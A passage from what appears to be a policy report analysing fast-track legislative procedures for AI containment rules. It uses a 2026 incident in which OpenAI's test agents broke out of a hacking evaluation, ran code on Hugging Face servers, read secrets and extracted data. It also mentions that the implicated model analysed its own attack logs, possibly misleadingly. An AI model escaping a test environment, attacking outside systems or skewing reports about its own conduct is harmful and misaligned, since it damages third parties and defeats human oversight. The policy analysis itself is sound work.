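| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident | The public, but not that OpenAI's agents were responsible |
| 19–21 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to the connection, which it announces on 21 July | Everyone |
| 26 August | METR and OpenAI publish their findings | Everyone, in much more detail |

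OpenAI learned of the break-in a week after it happened, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports. By then the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They had also read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, on OpenAI's systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

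A duty to report incidents might have helped before any new rule could. The FRONTIER Act would allow 72 hours to report an incident. Counting from the alert on 27 June, the government would have had a report by 30 June, 11 days before agents got into Hugging Face's servers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the bill from Representatives Lieu and Moran, would allow 15 days, until 12 July, when the attack was in progress. But OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop the test in June, so the company might not have thought it had anything to report.

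This scenario assumes that the draft procedure was already law and that GAO confirmed the incident as a trigger on the day OpenAI announced it. The commission proposes that developers cut every network connection between hacking tests and the internet, and that a monitoring system automatically stop a test when agents try to get out. The table shows the resulting deadlines, and the later ones if the commission waits for METR's findings before it starts.

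| Stage | Days allowed | Starting on 21 July | Starting on 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission publishes draft | 30 | 20 August | 25 September |
| Public responses close | 21 | 10 September | 16 October |
| Congress receives final text | 7 | 17 September | 23 October |
| Reading time ends | 14 | 1 October | 6 November |
| First chamber votes | 7 | 8 October | 13 November |
| Second chamber votes | 7 | 15 October | 20 November |
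| President signs or vetoes | 10, not counting Sundays | 27 October | 2 December |
| Rule binds developers | 30 | 26 November | 1 January 2027 |

In reality the House left in September and did not plan to return before the elections. If members had come back on 10 November, both chambers would have had to vote by 12 November, and the rule would have bound developers by 24 December. Waiting for METR would then have delayed the rule by only eight days.

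An interim agency rule would have been much faster. If an agency had written it in the same 30 days and then moved as fast as the Bureau of Industry and Security did in November, it could have filed the rule on 20 August and enforced it from 23 August. This assumes that the agency had clear authority from Congress and was exempt from taking public comments first. The ordinary process, with comments and two full White House reviews, would have lasted until about 17 May 2027.

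Regular order has no minimum length, because both chambers can pass a bill in a day if nobody objects. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. Their draft would have created a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Talks on the bill had stalled by the end of the month.

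On 1 October, Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* that a Republican objection had also stopped a separate AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner. The Senate passed two of Warner's other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency. By 5 December, 137 days after OpenAI's announcement, Congress had passed no containment rule. If Hashim's forecast for 2027 is right, the first could come next spring.

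Under the draft procedure, a majority in either chamber could have stopped the update, but one senator's objection could not. The president could also have stopped it with the support of 34 senators or 146 representatives. Speaker Johnson and President Trump both opposed mandatory rules, so the most likely result was a defeat, a veto or a House vote to suspend the timetable. If the procedure had run on schedule, members would at least have voted on containment within four weeks of an election.

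The evidence would also have had gaps. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months, though narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner. METR's own work fitted the timetable fairly well. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August, and their findings came out while the commission would have been taking public responses.

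But METR and OpenAI had agreed that the investigation would not cover the company's safeguards, the extent of the security breach or the planned fixes. A commission writing a containment rule would have needed to know about all three, and would have had to rely on OpenAI's account or use its own legal right of access. METR also had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of the agents' records, because there was too much for people to read. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that its analysis was misleading.

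The procedure's weakest point is that Congress has to anticipate the duty. The fast track can change how developers contain models only if the base statute already requires containment. The AI Kill Switch Act suggests that legislators might have left that requirement out. Its text is dated 13 July, the last day of the attack, and its definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during "structured testing", so it may not cover the Hugging Face break-in. It also applies only to companies that offer the technology to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, which might leave out a model that a company uses only internally. If a 2026 statute had contained the same gaps, the commission could not have filled them, and Congress would have had to do so through regular order.

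### Pausing a system within days

Some dangers require an order to pause a system within days, which is too little time for Congress to study and vote on it. Even an order issued within days would have come too late to protect Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's log, agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 on 11 July and were downloading its source code 44 hours later. Only automatic controls or people watching the test could have stopped them in time.

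An order could still have prevented a second attack. OpenAI started shutting down the tests on 19 July and stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. Four days later it shut down another version from the same family that it had missed. Government inspectors with a list of everything to switch off might have found that version sooner.

Officials have already used a makeshift version of this power. The export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 on 12 June also covered Mythos 5. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing its security concerns. The episode lasted 18 days, so a 45-day limit would not have required Congress to vote. A vote matters more when an order outlasts the first emergency.

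The AI Kill Switch Act would provide a proper legal basis. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown once it found that an incident had occurred, and fine a company up to $20 million for each day it disobeyed. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and 60 days to go to court. The department would have to answer the request for reconsideration within five days, but the request would fail if the department did not respond. Congress would get a report but no vote, and the bill sets no end date for the order. The FRONTIER Act's limits of 45 and then 90 days are better, though an official could keep renewing an order.

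Under the draft procedure, the Secretary of Commerce would have to report an order to Congress within two days, and the company would have the same quick appeal as in the AI Kill Switch Act. The commission would send Congress a text by day 21. After a week's reading, the chambers would vote by days 35 and 42. They could use the vote in three ways:

- Congress could confirm the order for up to 180 days, which would give the commission time to write a general rule.
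- It could amend the order, for example by allowing safety research on the paused model while keeping customers away from it. The commission would have to offer this version, because members could not write their own.
- It could end the order by rejecting the text or simply not passing it. The Secretary could not issue another order on the same facts.

The third option works only because the order lapses by default. If it continued until Congress ended it, the president could veto that measure.

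A recess could let an order lapse before Congress votes on it. If the Secretary had paused OpenAI's research model on 21 July, the votes would have fallen on 25 August and 1 September, when Congress is usually away, and the order would have lapsed on 4 September. The procedure could extend orders through a recess, but a president might then wait for a recess to act. Requiring members to return is safer, though neither chamber could force the other to comply.

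Confirming an order against one company also invites a constitutional challenge. The Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a named person or company without a trial. In 2018 a federal appeals court upheld a law that barred federal agencies from using software from the Russian company Kaspersky, because the law protected government networks and wasn't a punishment. A short pause based on published evidence would have a similar defence. That defence would be weaker if members had spent the debate denouncing the company.

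No vote would help if the Secretary refused to issue an order. Congress could pass its own pause under regular order, but a president who didn't want the order would probably veto it.

### Relaxing a threshold that covers too many companies

A threshold can become stricter or weaker without a vote, even if its number stays the same. Suppose that 10^26 operations of computing cost $100 million in 2027 and that the price halves every two years. By 2031 the same computing costs $25 million, so a threshold fixed at 10^26 operations covers much smaller projects. The AI Kill Switch Act instead covers systems that would cost more than $100 million in computing at current prices. On the same assumptions, that threshold would rise to 4 × 10^26 operations by 2031 and might not cover a dangerous model trained more cheaply.

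Revenue thresholds can also cover the wrong companies. The AI Kill Switch Act covers companies that operate "a system that incorporates" a large model, so it might apply to a software company that earns $500 million from a product built on another developer's model. That company could switch off its own product but not the model inside it.

Suppose the base statute sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, and by early 2031 it covers 30 companies. At 18 of them, no model has managed to take over even an easy test network. The commission proposes raising the threshold to 4 × 10^26 operations. Because this is exactly four times the old threshold, the proposal takes the faster route.

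| Stage | Raising the threshold | Exempting companies whose models have low test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Draft published | 1 February 2031 | 1 February 2031 |
| Final text | 1 March | 1 March |
| Reading time ends | 15 March | 30 May |
| Chambers vote by | 22 and 29 March | 6 and 13 June |
| President's deadline | 10 April | 25 June |
| Change takes effect | 10 May | 25 July |

Basing exemptions on low scores would match the danger more closely, and would keep a small company's model under the rules if it turned out to be good at hacking. But this counts as exempting a class of models, so it takes 76 days longer, and the procedure therefore favours the cruder solution. A drafter could use the faster route to let companies with low scores skip the most expensive tests, provided that the government still ran a cheap one.

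Five commissioners could block the higher threshold by backing a different text. Either chamber could vote it down, and the president could veto it. Large developers might quietly lobby against it, because the old threshold burdens their smaller competitors. Members might also fear ads accusing them of going easy on AI companies. But unneeded rules usually do less harm than missing ones, so a failed vote would probably be tolerable until the next February.

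Little scrutiny would be lost, since the companies have years of test results and the public has 21 days to challenge them. The more serious weakness is that the 18 companies would no longer have to test their models afterwards, so a model could become dangerous without anyone noticing. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview doubled its success rate on one British test network within about a month in 2026. GAO's six-month review should therefore include tests of a few exempt models, chosen without warning.

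An agency might handle this case better. The AI Kill Switch Act would have Homeland Security update its definitions every year by rule, with no vote in Congress. The draft procedure would take about 14 weeks from publication to effect, still much faster than an ordinary agency rule with full White House reviews. But if nearly everyone agrees on a higher threshold, the vote takes up Congress's time and adds little.

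### A new government tries bulk repeal

Suppose one party wins the presidency, the House and 51 Senate seats in November 2028 after promising to end AI safety rules. Dropping the fast track from the House rules would leave every existing test in force, so the new government tries to use the fast track instead.

The commission would be the party's first obstacle. The party's leaders would have chosen only four of the first eight members, and because terms are staggered, they couldn't replace even those four at once. They would need a fifth member's vote to send Congress a repeal. If they got it, the commission would publish its draft on 1 February and its final text on 1 March. Dropping tests requires a 90-day reading period, which would end on 30 May, and a separate vote on each test. The last votes would be due by 13 June. The duties in the base statute would survive, because repealing them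 would still take 60 senators.

A less patient majority could try to bypass the commission. On 22 January, two days after the inauguration, a senator introduces a resolution that deletes every test and raises the threshold to 10^30 operations, and asserts that it qualifies for the fast track. Opponents object that the commission never proposed it. Under the statute, waiving that objection takes 60 votes, but 51 senators can vote to reinterpret the rule, as they did with California's vehicle waivers in 2025. The House can waive its reading time by a simple majority, so the president could sign the repeal the same week.

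Nobody outside the majority could then block it, and courts would probably refuse to intervene. The country would lose the evidence file, the public responses, the 90 days and the separate votes, and members might not have a list of the tests they were deleting.

The fast track would have made this somewhat easier. The same 51 senators could abolish the filibuster for any bill, but some might refuse to do that and still accept a disputed reading of one AI statute. A drafter can reduce the temptation by making the resolution a fixed form with blanks only for the new numbers, tests and conditions. The majority would then have to break the rule openly, and some of its senators might refuse. It would fail if it lost two of them, or just one if the vice-president would not break a tie in its favor.

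The president could more easily have the Commerce Department announce, from 20 January, that it would no longer enforce the tests, as the Trump administration did with the chip export framework in 2025. This would not need a vote in Congress, and the draft procedure does not prevent it. The base statute could also let state attorneys general enforce the rules, though a party that opposed the rules would probably fight that clause from the start. Without that clause, developers could stop testing, but the rules would still be law, and the next president could enforce them without asking Congress.
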